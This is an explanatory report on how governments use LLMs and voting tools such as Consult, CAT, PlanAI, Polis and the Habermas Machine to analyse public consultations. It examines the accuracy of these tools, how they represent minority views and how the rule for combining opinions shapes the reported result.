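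Reviewers changed the themes assigned to 27 per cent of the replies in the second phase of the main consultation, adding 19,047 assignments and removing 6,498. Consult evidently missed themes more often than it assigned them wrongly. But the median check took 19 seconds, which left reviewers little time to notice themes that Consult had missed.

CAT's mapping scored 0.75 in the blind evaluation and 0.93 when researchers edited its output. Part of the difference is probably due to anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see. How much is unclear, because the two tests used different questions. Paid online workers wrote most of the replies in the blind test, while those in the other test came from a driving-test consultation and a survey of residents of Kharkiv in Ukraine. The department had also improved the tool before the driving-test consultation.

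Researchers seem to anchor on a colleague's coding as much as on a model's. For one question in the blind test, two of the department's researchers coded 50 replies separately, and their kappa was 0.77. For two other questions, each researcher checked a tenth of the other's finished coding, and their agreement score (apparently also kappa) was 0.99.

The best comparison of CAT with trained staff comes from the question that the two researchers coded separately. CAT's kappa with the human coding was 0.60, below the 0.77 between the researchers. On each of the eight questions coded by online workers, CAT agreed with the workers slightly more than they agreed with each other, by 0.02 to 0.05. CAT may therefore be a little better than a paid online worker and worse than a professional, although 50 replies to one question are too few to be sure.

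An early test of Consult supports the same conclusion. A senior policy adviser decided the correct themes for replies to three questions. DSIT reports that Consult matched the adviser's themes 62 per cent of the time, compared with 70 to 73 per cent for two junior colleagues. The colleagues agreed with each other only 62 per cent of the time. They also made procedural errors, such as skipping a reply, in about 2.5 per cent of cases, while Consult made none. That version of Consult used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so a current model would probably do better.

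A department could measure anchoring directly by giving the same replies to two randomly chosen groups of coders. One group would edit the model's answers, and the other would code the replies without seeing those answers.

### The 83 per cent figure

In 2025 the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed water regulation in England and Wales, used Consult to help analyse its call for evidence. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* reports that the tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and that experts took 22 hours to check the results. It also reports that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83 per cent of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55 per cent of the time. Horton (2025), in *Government-built AI ‘Consult’ Saves Thousands of Staff Days*,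 gives figures of 83 and 55 per cent but leaves out "one or both", describing the first as agreement with human analysts.

The two percentages aren't comparable, because Consult had two chances to match someone and each team had only one. A tool that matched each team 59 per cent of the time, independently, would match at least one team 83 per cent of the time (1 − 0.41 × 0.41).

The gap is smaller in a fair comparison. According to the Incubator for AI's *Insights*, reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 64 to 69 per cent of responses, apparently one figure for each team. Agreement, measured by F1 score, was 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and the two teams, and 0.74 between the teams themselves. Consult still scored higher, but both teams were editing its suggestions, which gave it an advantage.

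These figures also suggest roughly how often Consult was clearly wrong. It matched one team on 64 per cent of responses, the other on 69 and at least one on 83, so it matched both on 50 per cent (64 + 69 − 83). The teams matched each other on 55 per cent, so on about 5 per cent they agreed with each other but not with Consult. Those are its most likely mistakes, apart from any that neither team noticed. The teams disagreed on the other 45 per cent, so there was no settled answer to compare with Consult's.

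Such disagreements matter when themes are close together. The Independent Water Commission (2025) published the top five themes from 361 people who had chosen "other" as their main priority for the water system. They were nationalisation (19 per cent), safe and clean water (16), climate resilience (11), holistic water management (10), and regulation and accountability (9). Neighbouring themes among the last three are only about four replies apart. The first two could also change places, because if nationalisation were overcounted as much as Scotland's theme A, and clean water undercounted as much as theme B, the correct figures would be about 15 and 19 per cent. In its guidance, the Department for Transport prefers phrases such as "a dominant view" to exact percentages, and such phrases are more accurate when gaps are this small.

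The Commission's policy experts still read in full, and individually analysed, the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities sent outside the questionnaire. Most members of the public who responded did so through campaigns, which supplied 96 per cent of the 50,114 responses.

### Whether accuracy varies between groups

If a model classified some people's replies less accurately, its counts would under-represent them even if its average score were high. The Incubator for AI checked for this by disability in the benefits consultation and found no meaningful difference. The F1 score was 0.819 for people who reported a disability or health condition and 0.815 for those who did not. Reviewers marked 4.4 per cent of replies from each group as raising something outside the list of themes, so the themes covered both groups about equally well.

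The Department for Transport used 3,612 replies to test whether CAT's accuracy varied by age, disability, education, ethnicity, gender or language. It found no consistent pattern. Accuracy was about 0.01 lower for people whose main language isn't English, which could easily be chance. But the respondents came from a paid online survey panel, and only seven had no formal qualifications and only eleven were 70 or older, so the test shows little about people who find writing difficult.

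### Common themes and rare ones

The evidence is fairly good for common themes. In the benefits consultation, the reviewers' corrections moved themes by half a place in the ranking on average, and only 4 of 140 themes moved more than two places. Officials who want to know roughly which concerns are widespread can use such a table, provided they treat near ties as ties.

That test left out themes found in fewer than 5 per cent of the replies to a question. With about 4,160 replies per question, about 200 people could have made the same point and the test would still have left it out. Reviewers also marked 4.5 per cent of replies, or about 3,200, as containing a point that wasn't on the list. The Incubator reasonably takes this low share as a sign that the list missed no common theme, but those replies could still contain hundreds of different rare points.

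CAT does look for rare points. Staff who reviewed its golden insights in live consultations ended up with 749, and 90 per cent of these came from CAT. But staff usually read only a sample of the comments. In the department's example, staff with 5,000 replies would start with 120, a number chosen to catch themes that appear in at least 5 per cent of replies. If only three people had made a point, the chance of finding even one of their comments in that sample would be about 7 per cent. The 90 per cent figure therefore shows that staff valued most of what CAT found, but it is little evidence of what CAT missed. The exception is a call for evidence on net zero ports, where staff read all the replies, an average of 34 per question. They added no golden insights to CAT's, but they could see its list.

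A hand-coded sample can't show how many comments on a rare theme the model has missed. Suppose five of 10,000 comments report that a cycle route floods, and the model finds two of them. Staff who then read 300 of the remaining comments would almost certainly find no mention of flooding, but that result would be consistent with up to 1 per cent of the rest mentioning it, or about 100 people.

Staff can miss rare themes too. If they write their list of themes after reading 200 of the 10,000 comments, they have only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing any of the five reports of flooding. A model that reads every comment could find all five, which may be the best reason to use one. CAT's blind evaluation counted rare themes together with common ones, and Consult's ranking test left rare themes out, so neither shows how often a model finds them.

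## What a written summary leaves out

A written summary may be too short to include every concern that a table of themes can list. In October 2025 Canada's industry department asked the public 26 questions about a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people sent in about 64,600 responses, according to the Government of Canada's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). The department analysed these with LLMs from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and staff reviewed the work at several stages. Geist (2026) objected in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the government's report made opinion look more united than it was.

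Sachit Mahajan of ETH Zurich tried to measure what the department's summaries had left out by comparing two of them with what people had written (*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, 2026). Each summary was six sentences long. One covered 2,496 usable English responses on education and skills, and the other covered 2,757 on safety and public trust.

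### Six sentences for 2,496 people

The summary had one sentence on education for every 416 participants, or 17 per cent of them. If each view had been given space in proportion to its support, the 173 people (7 per cent) who criticised the way schools adopt technology would have received less than half a sentence. A writer can leave such a group out or include it in a broader statement, such as "some raised concerns about implementation", which hides what the concerns were.

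Mahajan also extracted key phrases from both texts. On education, 77 per cent of the summary's phrases matched something participants had written, but the summary captured only 13 per cent of the participants' phrases. Mahajan calls this pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression". But any honest summary of that length would show much the same gap, because the summary contained only 30 key phrases and the participants' responses contained 2,272. Even if all 30 had come from participants, and each had matched ten of their phrases, the summary would have captured only 300 of the 2,272, which is also 13 per cent.

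The length of a summary largely determines how much it leaves out. Whether it treats people fairly depends on whose views are missing.

### Minority opinions in DeliberationBank

To test this, Zhu, Yang and colleagues created DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions and judgments (*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, 2025). They asked 3,000 Americans to each write an opinion on one of ten questions, with 300 people per question. Five questions offered two sides, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone. The other five were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. Five LLMs then wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

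A further 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one of the questions and rated a summary from 1 to 5 on four measures:

- representativeness, or how far the summary reflected their own view
- informativeness, or how much useful information it gave
- neutrality, or how balanced it was
- policy approval, or whether they would want policymakers to use it.

The researchers wanted to compare every summary with every opinion behind it, which required far more ratings than people could supply. They trained a small model on 3,600 of the judgments to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary. On the other 900 judgments, its predictions correlated with people's actual ratings at about 0.48. The best general-purpose LLM reached only about 0.20, so a council shouldn't rely on a chatbot to judge whether a summary is fair.

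Zhu and colleagues used this small model to score summaries by 18 LLMs on a scale from 0 to 1. The average across the four measures ranged only from 0.55 for the weakest LLM to 0.62 for the strongest. Scores rose as the number of opinions increased from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

The researchers looked for minority opinions in two ways. They collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about AI, and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. They also used software to find opinions unlike others on the same side or subject.

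| Minority group | Question | Shortfall in representativeness |
|---|---|---|
| People who thought their view was unusual | Tariffs | up to 0.08 |
| People who thought their view was unusual | How AI changed their lives | about 0.02 |
| Unusual opinions found by software | Tariffs | 0.03 |
| Unusual opinions found by software | How AI changed their lives | 0.04 |
| Unusual opinions found by software | All ten questions | 0.036 |
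| Random groups of the same size | All ten questions | 0.001 |

One point on the original five-point scale equals 0.125 on the model's scale. The average shortfall for unusual opinions was therefore about 0.3 points out of 5, and the largest shortfall on tariffs was about 0.6. That is a modest difference for any one person. But all 18 LLMs had similar shortfalls across the ten questions, between 0.031 and 0.040 on the model's scale, so switching LLMs would hardly have helped.

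The people found by the two methods overlapped by less than 10 per cent. One participant thought their view was unusual, but many others had also written that they weren't sure what tariffs would do and wanted more data. The software picked out someone who argued that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, but that person didn't think their view was unusual. An organiser who relied on participants to say whether they were in a minority would miss many of the rarest arguments.

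The result for unusual opinions is partly due to the method. An opinion unlike all the others will usually be unlike a summary of them too, even if a person writes the summary. Zhu and colleagues tested only LLMs, so they had no human summaries to compare. The method explains less of the shortfall for people who only thought they were in a minority, since many of their opinions resembled everyone else's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that these people write less confidently or clearly, which makes their comments easier to overlook.

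A comment's position in the input seems to matter less. The researchers gave two LLMs 500 and then 1,000 comments on each of two questions. Representativeness didn't consistently rise or fall from the start of the list to the end, although the paper's introduction lists order bias among its findings. That test could miss a dip in the middle, and many consultations receive far more than 1,000 comments. A simple precaution is to shuffle the comments and summarise them several times, much as the British tool CAT does when it drafts themes.

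### The coverage score

Mahajan measured how similar the texts were instead of predicting people's ratings. An embedding model is an AI model that converts a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. Cosine similarity compares two lists, a and b:

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) / (length of a × length of b)

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Real lists contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose a comment's list is (3, 4) and a summary has two sentences, with lists (4, 3) and (5, 0). All three lists have length 5. The comment's similarity to the first sentence is (12 + 12) / 25, or 0.96, and its similarity to the second is 15 / 25, or 0.60.

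A comment's coverage score is its highest similarity to any sentence in the summary, which is 0.96 in this case. In Canada, the average score was 0.51 on education and 0.53 on trust.

Mahajan used the score to estimate how the form of a response affected its coverage, after adjusting for other features of the text. The shortest fifth of responses scored about 0.04 lower than the rest, roughly a third of a standard deviation. Responses that were unusual within their own topic group scored up to 0.01 lower. Assertive language raised coverage by about 0.02. Cautious language also raised it slightly, by 0.003 on education and 0.014 on trust. This doesn't fit the idea that summaries leave out hesitant comments.

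Some of the penalty for short responses may come from the measure. A five-word comment gives an embedding model little to compare with a full sentence, even when the sentence reports the comment correctly.

### Random text as a baseline

An average coverage of 0.51 is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the first version of the paper, published in April 2026, Mahajan drew six participants at random, treated their submissions as the summary, and repeated this 2,000 times. On average, the random submissions scored 0.565 on education and 0.579 on trust, and the official summaries scored lower on both. The paper concluded that the official summaries represented people worse than randomly chosen participants would have.

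That comparison didn't control for the length of the texts. Each submission combined one person's answers to up to three questions, while the official text consisted of single sentences. If a submission had 100 words and a summary sentence had 25, six submissions would contain 600 words that could touch on other people's concerns, compared with 150 in six summary sentences.

In the revised abstract, Mahajan compares the official summaries with random text of exactly the same length and reverses the April claim. The official summaries had higher average coverage, although whether the difference was statistically significant depended on the embedding model. The Canadian consultation is therefore not evidence that AI summaries are worse than chance. It isn't strong evidence that they are good either, because a useful summary should easily beat random text.

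### Where low coverage concentrates

The April version also described 16.9 per cent of participants on education and 15.3 per cent on trust as "excluded". Mahajan counted people as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. About 16 per cent of any bell-shaped distribution falls below that cutoff, however good the summary is. Moving the cutoff changes the Canadian figures roughly as it would for a bell curve.

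| Standard deviations below average | Bell curve | Education | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 31.8% | 26.4% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 16.9% | 15.3% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.6% |

Mahajan used software to sort the responses into groups by subject. If a better summary raised everyone's coverage by the same amount, the average would rise too, and the same number of people would count as excluded. We therefore learn little about the summaries from the totals, but it does matter who is excluded. If low coverage were spread evenly, about 17 per cent of each education group would count as excluded.

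| Education group | People | Share below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Critics of educational technology | 173 | 79% |
| Opponents of AI in society | 387 | 40% |
| Holistic education and community | 304 | 35% |
| Six other groups combined | 1,632 | about 1.5% |

Of the 193 people who distrusted technology and its oversight, 88 per cent fell below Mahajan's coverage threshold. The percentages here come from the April version, in which the groups ranked in the same order at every threshold Mahajan tried. The revised abstract also reports that low coverage was concentrated among critics of educational technology and people who distrusted technology and its oversight.

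Criticism alone doesn't explain low coverage. The six other education groups include 304 people who were sceptical about AI in education. Only about 24 people in those groups fell below the line, so at most 8 per cent of the sceptics did. The education summary had a sentence about job losses and dependence on AI, which may have covered many of their worries. The critics of educational technology wrote about companies exploiting data and gaining control over what schools use, and none of the six sentences was mainly about that. The trust summary reported strong scepticism and calls for strict regulation. "Illusion of consensus" therefore describes some parts of the official report better than others.

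The department could reply that someone who rejects AI in schools hasn't answered a question about how to build AI skills. That might justify a shorter mention, but a minister planning to put AI in classrooms needs to know that some people object to the whole idea.

The score is less reliable for individuals than for groups. Two other embedding models classified 86 to 91 per cent of participants the same way as the first. But if each model puts 16 per cent of people below the threshold, chance would produce 73 per cent agreement, so Cohen's kappa is only about 0.48 to 0.67. The models did agree on which groups had the lowest coverage.

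People with low coverage on one topic were also more likely to have low coverage on the other. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 fell below the threshold on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Mahajan attributes this partly to how people write. The overlap could equally reflect what they think, because someone who rejects AI in schools will probably reject it elsewhere.

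### The right subject, the wrong position

A high coverage score doesn't show that the summary reported someone's position correctly. "Schools should teach with AI" and "Schools should not teach with AI" share a subject and nearly all their words, so an embedding model may give them similar lists of numbers. A summary that reported opponents as supporters could then score well.

The score can also be high when the summary omits a point. For example, a summary sentence about air quality and side streets might closely resemble the Mill Lane resident's comment without mentioning disabled parking.

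Mahajan checked positions separately by having a model compare each education sentence with the most similar responses. The model classified one of the six sentences as matching what people had said, four as softening it and one as reversing it. The supposed reversal was a statement that participants emphasised critical thinking "over narrow technical training". In the most similar responses, participants wanted critical thinking and the humanities to replace training focused on AI, so the statement looks more like a softening than a reversal.

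The model's answers on education were fairly consistent across five runs, but that doesn't show they were right. Its answers on trust varied too much for Mahajan to use. An organiser would need people to compare the summary with a sample of responses.

### Comparisons with human summaries

In winter 2024–25 the shared planning service for Cambridge and South Cambridgeshire compared AI and human summaries of comments on three draft planning documents. Officers first summarised the comments as usual, which took 18.5 hours. PlanAI, an LLM that researchers at the University of Liverpool had trained on 15 years of local consultation data, then did the same job in 16 minutes. The Local Government Association's *Greater Cambridge Shared Planning* reports a time saving of over 60 per cent, much less than the 99 per cent calculated from those times, perhaps because officers still read every comment.

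The University of Liverpool's *Researchers harness the power of AI to transform planning consultations* reports that the project team found no noticeable difference in quality between summaries by its tool, PlanAI, and those by planning officers. The team was judging its own tool, and the five pairs of summaries in Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *The use of Artificial Intelligence in Planning* differ. PlanAI's version is longer in four of them and often includes points the officer left out. In one case, the officer reported that a document about a hospital campus said too little about the need to improve the existing hospital. PlanAI wrote about three times as much and listed objections to five other paragraphs, but left out the officer's point. The original comments don't appear alongside the summaries, so readers can't tell which version is closer to what the person wrote.

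Those pairs summarise one comment at a time. A report on a whole consultation can't include every comment in full, and officials also need to know how common each view is. The UK's housing ministry (MHCLG) funded tests of PlanAI with five more planning authorities. Its *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports efficiency gains of about 90 per cent, although some authorities took two to three weeks to prepare the data and revise the output. Until staff had the tool adjusted, some reports on themes didn't distinguish issues that many people had raised from issues that few had, so a councillor could have mistaken a rare concern for a common one.

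Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* describes a trial in which Australia's corporate regulator had Llama2-70B, an open model from Meta, summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Riotact (2024) reported that the AI summaries scored lower than the human ones on every criterion, and assessors thought they could create extra work because staff would have to check the facts. That model is now far out of date. Victoria University of Wellington's *Artificial Intelligence* reports that three New Zealand ministries tried three different LLMs. Testing several models makes it less likely that one weak model will determine how the whole approach is judged.

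Neither the British nor the Australian comparison gave people and an LLM the same large set of comments and the same word limit, then measured whose views each left out. Canadian civil servants writing six sentences by hand might have neglected the same critics.

### Better summaries at the same length

MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) describes a version of the tool in Greater Cambridge that summarises a comment as someone submits it and lets them correct the summary before the councils receive it. The experiment by Barari and colleagues showed that people tend to approve inaccurate paraphrases, so this check will catch only some mistakes. It also can't stop the final report from leaving the comment out. About 5 per cent of respondents to the area's latest local plan consultation opted out of AI summaries, and officers analysed their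 responses by hand.

An LLM can also revise a summary after a check for missing content. *LongSumEval* (2026) tested a method that uses questions and answers to find a summary's weaknesses, then has a model rewrite it. Coverage, or how much of the source the summary includes, rose by 40 per cent for patents and by 9 to 36 per cent for news articles and research papers. On one set of research papers, however, the revised summaries were 6 per cent less consistent with the originals. Public comments are a harder test than patents, which have a single line of argument, because the comments contradict one another.

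Mahajan tested extractive summaries as a remedy on consultation responses. An extractive summary consists of text selected from what participants wrote, whereas most LLM summaries use new words. Software can choose the sentences one at a time, each time adding the one that raises average coverage most.

Suppose 100 people comment on the high-street closure: 60 about air quality, 25 about deliveries and 15 about disabled parking. A summary sentence has a coverage score of 0.8 for each comment on its subject and 0.4 for every other comment.

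| Sentence added | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| Air quality | 0.64 |
| Deliveries | 0.74 |
| Disabled parking | 0.80 |

A second sentence about air quality would have added nothing, so the software moves on to people whom the summary hasn't yet covered.

In the revised abstract, Mahajan reports that extractive summaries of the same length as the official ones had better coverage, both on average and for the worst-served participants. The summaries were tested on submissions that had not been used to choose their text, so they gained nothing from quoting the people they were scored on. The official summaries could therefore have covered more of what people wrote without being longer.

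Some of that advantage may come from style, since participants' sentences often sound more like each other than like a government report. The software also chose text to maximise the same measure that Mahajan used to judge it. Human readers would need to confirm that the extractive summaries represent people better.

Extractive summaries have the advantage that every sentence came from a participant, whereas Mahajan's analysis classed three of the six official sentences on education as inferences that participants hadn't stated directly. But six quotations can't show how many people agree with each one, and a vivid quotation may make a rare view seem common. A department could keep its rewritten overview, give the count for each theme, and use a few of its sentences to quote people from the groups with the lowest coverage. In Canada, that would have meant quoting at least one critic of educational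 technology.

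## How many opinions are combined into one result

Even when officials have recorded every opinion correctly, the rule for combining them can change what the public appears to want. Suppose a council asks 100 residents about a shopping street. Sixty want more parking and forty want a bus lane. Each group has five points of its own, which every member makes. All 100 would also accept five pieces of upkeep, such as repairing the pavement, but hardly anyone brings these up. The council's report has room for five statements.

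| Rule | Parking statements | Bus-lane statements | Upkeep statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most often mentioned | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepted by both groups | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Proportional | 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each parking point has 60 mentions and each bus-lane point has 40, so ranking by frequency fills every place with parking points. Similarly, in elections where people cast five votes for five seats, 60 per cent of voters can fill every seat. A proportional rule gives one place for every 20 residents. All three reports are accurate, but a councillor who read only the first would think nobody wanted a bus lane, and one who read only the second would think the street had no dispute.

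Asking people to vote on statements, instead of counting what they mention, doesn't settle how to combine their opinions. *Improving Bowling Green / Warren County*, a web page that applies eleven selection rules to 896 comments from a consultation in Kentucky, describes each selection with two measures. Popularity is the total number of positive votes for the chosen comments, and inclusion is the share of participants who liked at least one of them. Five parking statements would have a popularity of 300 and an inclusion of 60 per cent. The proportional report would have a popularity of 260 and include everyone. The upkeep report would have a popularity of 500 and also include everyone, so it does at least as well as the others on both measures, although an "agree" vote doesn't record how much someone cares.

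### Polis and agreement across groups

Polis is an open-source consultation website that national and local governments have used in Taiwan, Finland, the Netherlands and elsewhere. The organiser writes some opening statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 conversations and found a median of 23 opening statements per conversation. Participants see one statement at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to other people's.

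The software then groups people by how they voted. It builds a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement, and fills each gap with that statement's average vote. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map, on which people who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into two to five groups. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains how Polis then scores each statement:

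score = (A₁ + 1)/(S₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1)/(S₂ + 2) × …

Here A is the number of people in a group who agree with the statement, and S is the number in that group who voted on it. The added 1 and 2 keep statements with very few votes from getting extreme scores. If Polis split the street's residents into the 60 and the 40, "repair the pavement" would score 61/62 × 41/42, or 0.96. Each parking statement would score 61/62 × 1/42, or 0.02, and each bus-lane statement would also score about 0.02. The project designed the score so that even a small group, if united, can stop a statement from ranking high.

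Taiwan used Polis when rules for ride-sharing services divided the public. In *AI to Amplify Civic Participation*, Tang (2026), a former digital minister of Taiwan, argues that because participants can't reply, they have an incentive to find wording that others can live with. Polis was one stage in setting the ride-sharing rules, and its score didn't decide them. Tang writes that the statements with support across groups went on to discussions with the people affected and then to the slower work of regulation.

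In 2025, Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding Warren County used Polis to ask residents what the area should be like in 2050. According to the results website, *We Asked. You answered*, 7,890 residents voted 1,034,868 times in 33 days. Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) reports about 4,000 ideas. Participants cast an average of 131 votes each, which would cover about 3 per cent of the ideas if all of them were open to voting.

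The organisers emphasised how much people agreed. Sam Ford, who helped run the project, told StateScoop that a high proportion of statements had at least 80 per cent agreement. Doug Gorman, the county's elected head, was pleased that over 80 per cent of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive, according to Bowling Green Daily News' *What Could BG Be?* But agreement is normal on Polis. In Gelauff's conversations, 82 per cent of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. People who agree on redeveloping a riverfront may also disagree about what to build there or who should pay.

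The software affects which statements people see. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues explain in *Polis* that it favours statements that are new, help to place people on the map or build consensus. Gelauff worked out that if two statements had ten votes each and were the same distance from the centre of the map, one that everyone agreed with would be 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everyone disagreed with. A bug switched this weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026.

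The groups are also uncertain. The software looks for at least two groups, however much the participants agree, and it found exactly two in three-quarters of the conversations. It updates the groups as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous result, so the outcome can depend on the order of the votes. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, their number changed in 42 of 112 conversations, though neither result is necessarily right.

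Grouping participants differently can change which statements win. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) tested a reconstruction of Polis's score on ballots from the 2007 French presidential election that let voters approve of several of the 12 candidates. The centrist François Bayrou came 11th, although 47 per cent of voters approved of him. He came first on two other measures of support across divides, neither of which relies on a single grouping.

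The same three measures each ranked a different comment first in a Polis conversation about a $15 minimum wage in Seattle. The top comment under Polis's score was a worry that customers would spend less as prices rose. The top comments under the other two measures were one saying that businesses should pay a livable wage and one calling the policy "a good if imperfect start". An official who read only the top comment would see concern about the policy under Polis's score and support for it under the other two.

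Missing votes make the problem worse. Blair and colleagues hid some of the French votes and simulated how Polis chooses what to show people. When they hid most of the votes, the Polis rankings tended to run opposite to the ranking from the full data. The rankings from the two other measures stayed close to the originals. In a typical Polis dataset, about 85 per cent of possible votes are missing.

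One of those measures scores a statement by adding up how often each pair of its supporters disagrees on other statements. This removes the need for groups, but "repair the pavement" would still win on the shopping street. The 60 people who approve of a parking statement never disagree with one another, so that statement would score zero.

### The Habermas Machine

Polis can rank only statements that someone has written. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, built a system at Google DeepMind that writes new ones. They called it the Habermas Machine, after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who emphasised the role of communication in reaching agreement. It works with small groups:

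1. Each member writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafts 16 possible group statements. Another predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank them.
3. The software combines the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats the process until it has four statements.
4. The members rank these four, and the software again picks a winner.
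5. The members write critiques of the winner. The models use these to produce revised statements, which the members also rank.
6. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The whole procedure takes about 15 minutes per question. The software combines rankings using the Schulze method, an election rule under which a statement wins if a majority prefers it to each of the others.

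Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that the preference was modest, at just over 56 per cent. Groups were less divided after using the system, but not after only reading one another's opinions. The team repeated its findings in a demographically representative UK sample.

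*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reports that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. Choosing well among drafts therefore mattered more than how the model wrote them.

The system also seems to treat minorities better than ordinary LLM summaries do, which tend to represent unusual opinions less well. The team estimated how much each person's opinion contributed to the text of the winning statement. Minorities had influence in proportion to their size in the first round, and more after the critiques. But this method compares texts, so a statement could discuss a minority's concerns at length and still support the majority's position.

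Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that this influence holds only on average, because the Schulze method lets even a slight majority override everyone else. Suppose the system offers the street's residents three statements: more parking, a bus lane, or a bus lane at rush hour with parking the rest of the day. The 60 residents who want parking and the 40 who want a bus lane all rank their own proposal first, the compromise second and the other group's proposal last. More parking beats each alternative by 60 votes to 40, so it wins, even though the system is supposed to find common ground.

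Chooi and colleagues would use a rule called the proportional veto core instead. It lets a group block a statement if all its members prefer enough of the alternatives:

share of alternatives they prefer > 1 − group's share of the people

To block a statement, the 40 residents must prefer more than 60 per cent of the alternatives to it. They prefer two of the three statements, or 67 per cent, to more parking, so they can block it. The other 60 residents must prefer more than 40 per cent. They prefer both other statements to the bus lane, so they can block it. Neither group can block the compromise, so it wins.

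The result depends on what the model drafts, because a group's power to veto a statement depends on the share of drafts its members prefer. When Chooi and colleagues tested the idea on preferences simulated by ChatGPT, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements that large groups would have blocked. LLMs did well when asked to write common-ground statements directly, unless the researchers gave them poor information about the population.

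Changing the election rule doesn't address a more basic criticism from Lazar and Manuali, that people may approve of a statement because it is vague enough to hide their disagreement. They also expect people to be less willing to compromise when the stakes are higher than in an experiment. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) similarly argues that rankings can't show whether participants reasoned their way to a shared position or merely accepted the wording, though it doesn't call the 2024 result wrong.

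All 100 residents would probably approve the statement "The street should work for everyone". An organiser could test whether they agree on more than the wording by asking each person what the statement commits the council to do. If 60 answer "keep the parking" and 40 answer "build the bus lane", they still disagree about what the council should do.

### Several statements instead of one

Another approach is to report several statements that together represent everyone, even if they contradict one another. Fish and colleagues developed generative social choice, which does this with LLMs. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes how it chooses k statements for n people. A model drafts a statement and predicts how highly each person would rate it. The n/k people who support it most then count as represented, and the procedure repeats with everyone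 else.

In the street example, n/k is 100/5, or 20. Each of the first three rounds could produce a parking statement and remove 20 of the 60 people. Statements for the remaining 40 people would then fill the last two places.

The standard behind such methods is justified representation. If a report contains k statements for n people, any group of at least n/k people with shared preferences should get at least one statement. With yes-or-no votes, this is a weak requirement, because a report fails it only if the members of such a group all approve of some missing statement and none of them approves of anything in the report. Since everyone accepts "repair the pavement", including it would satisfy the standard for all 100 residents, whatever the other four statements were.

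Ratings make the test stricter. If the 40 people rate a bus lane 5 out of 5 and every upkeep item 2, a report containing only upkeep fails, because more than 20 people would have preferred the same missing statement.

Justified representation also sets only a minimum for each group. A report with one parking statement and four bus-lane statements would pass, even though it would wrongly suggest that most residents wanted a bus lane. Fish and colleagues therefore use a balanced version, in which each statement must represent an equal number of people. With 20 people per statement, the street's report must contain three parking statements and two bus-lane statements.

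In a pilot with hundreds of participants, their method produced five statements on how chatbots should adapt to individual users. Lazar and Manuali report that on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", while the other 16 per cent saw significant differences.

Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, in *Generative Social Choice*, replaced the fixed number of statements with a word limit. In a 100-word report, the 40 residents would be entitled to 40 words, which they could use for one detailed statement or several short ones. Their method, PROSE, works directly from written comments. On four datasets of drug reviews and opinions about improving a city, it beat four simpler methods on both satisfaction and proportionality. But its guarantee weakens as the model's predictions of people's ratings become less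 accurate.

Lazar and Manuali object that these methods don't let the losing side inspect the procedure. A council can show the 40 how it counted votes, but it can't show them exactly how an LLM arrived at a statement, and a second run might produce a different one. The council could partly answer this objection by asking residents to rate the finished statements. Anyone could then check whether the report satisfied the standard, whether a person or an LLM wrote it.

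### Auditing a slate of questions

De, Gelauff and colleagues (2025), in *Question the Questions*, developed such a check for deliberative polls. Participants in these events propose questions for a panel of experts, but there is time for only 5 to 15 of them. The audit gives each selection a score:

score = c × k / n

Here c is the size of the largest group with a valid complaint. A group has a valid complaint if all its members value one missing question more than any of them values any selected question. A score below 1 passes. With five parking statements, the street's report would score 40 × 5 / 100, or 2. Replacing one of them with a bus-lane statement would lower the score to 0.

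The researchers audited 12 expert panels from polls on American democratic reform and on AI. They couldn't ask participants to rate every question, so they assumed that people valued a question more the closer it was to their own, and measured closeness with cosine similarity. For each panel, they had GPT-4o write 100 sets of questions.

| Questions | Panels with a passing score |
|---|---|
| Participants' questions chosen at random (average score) | 0 of 12 |
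| Participants' questions chosen by the moderator | 6 of 12 |
| Written by the LLM (average score) | 9 of 12 |
| Written by the LLM (best of 100 sets) | 12 of 12 |
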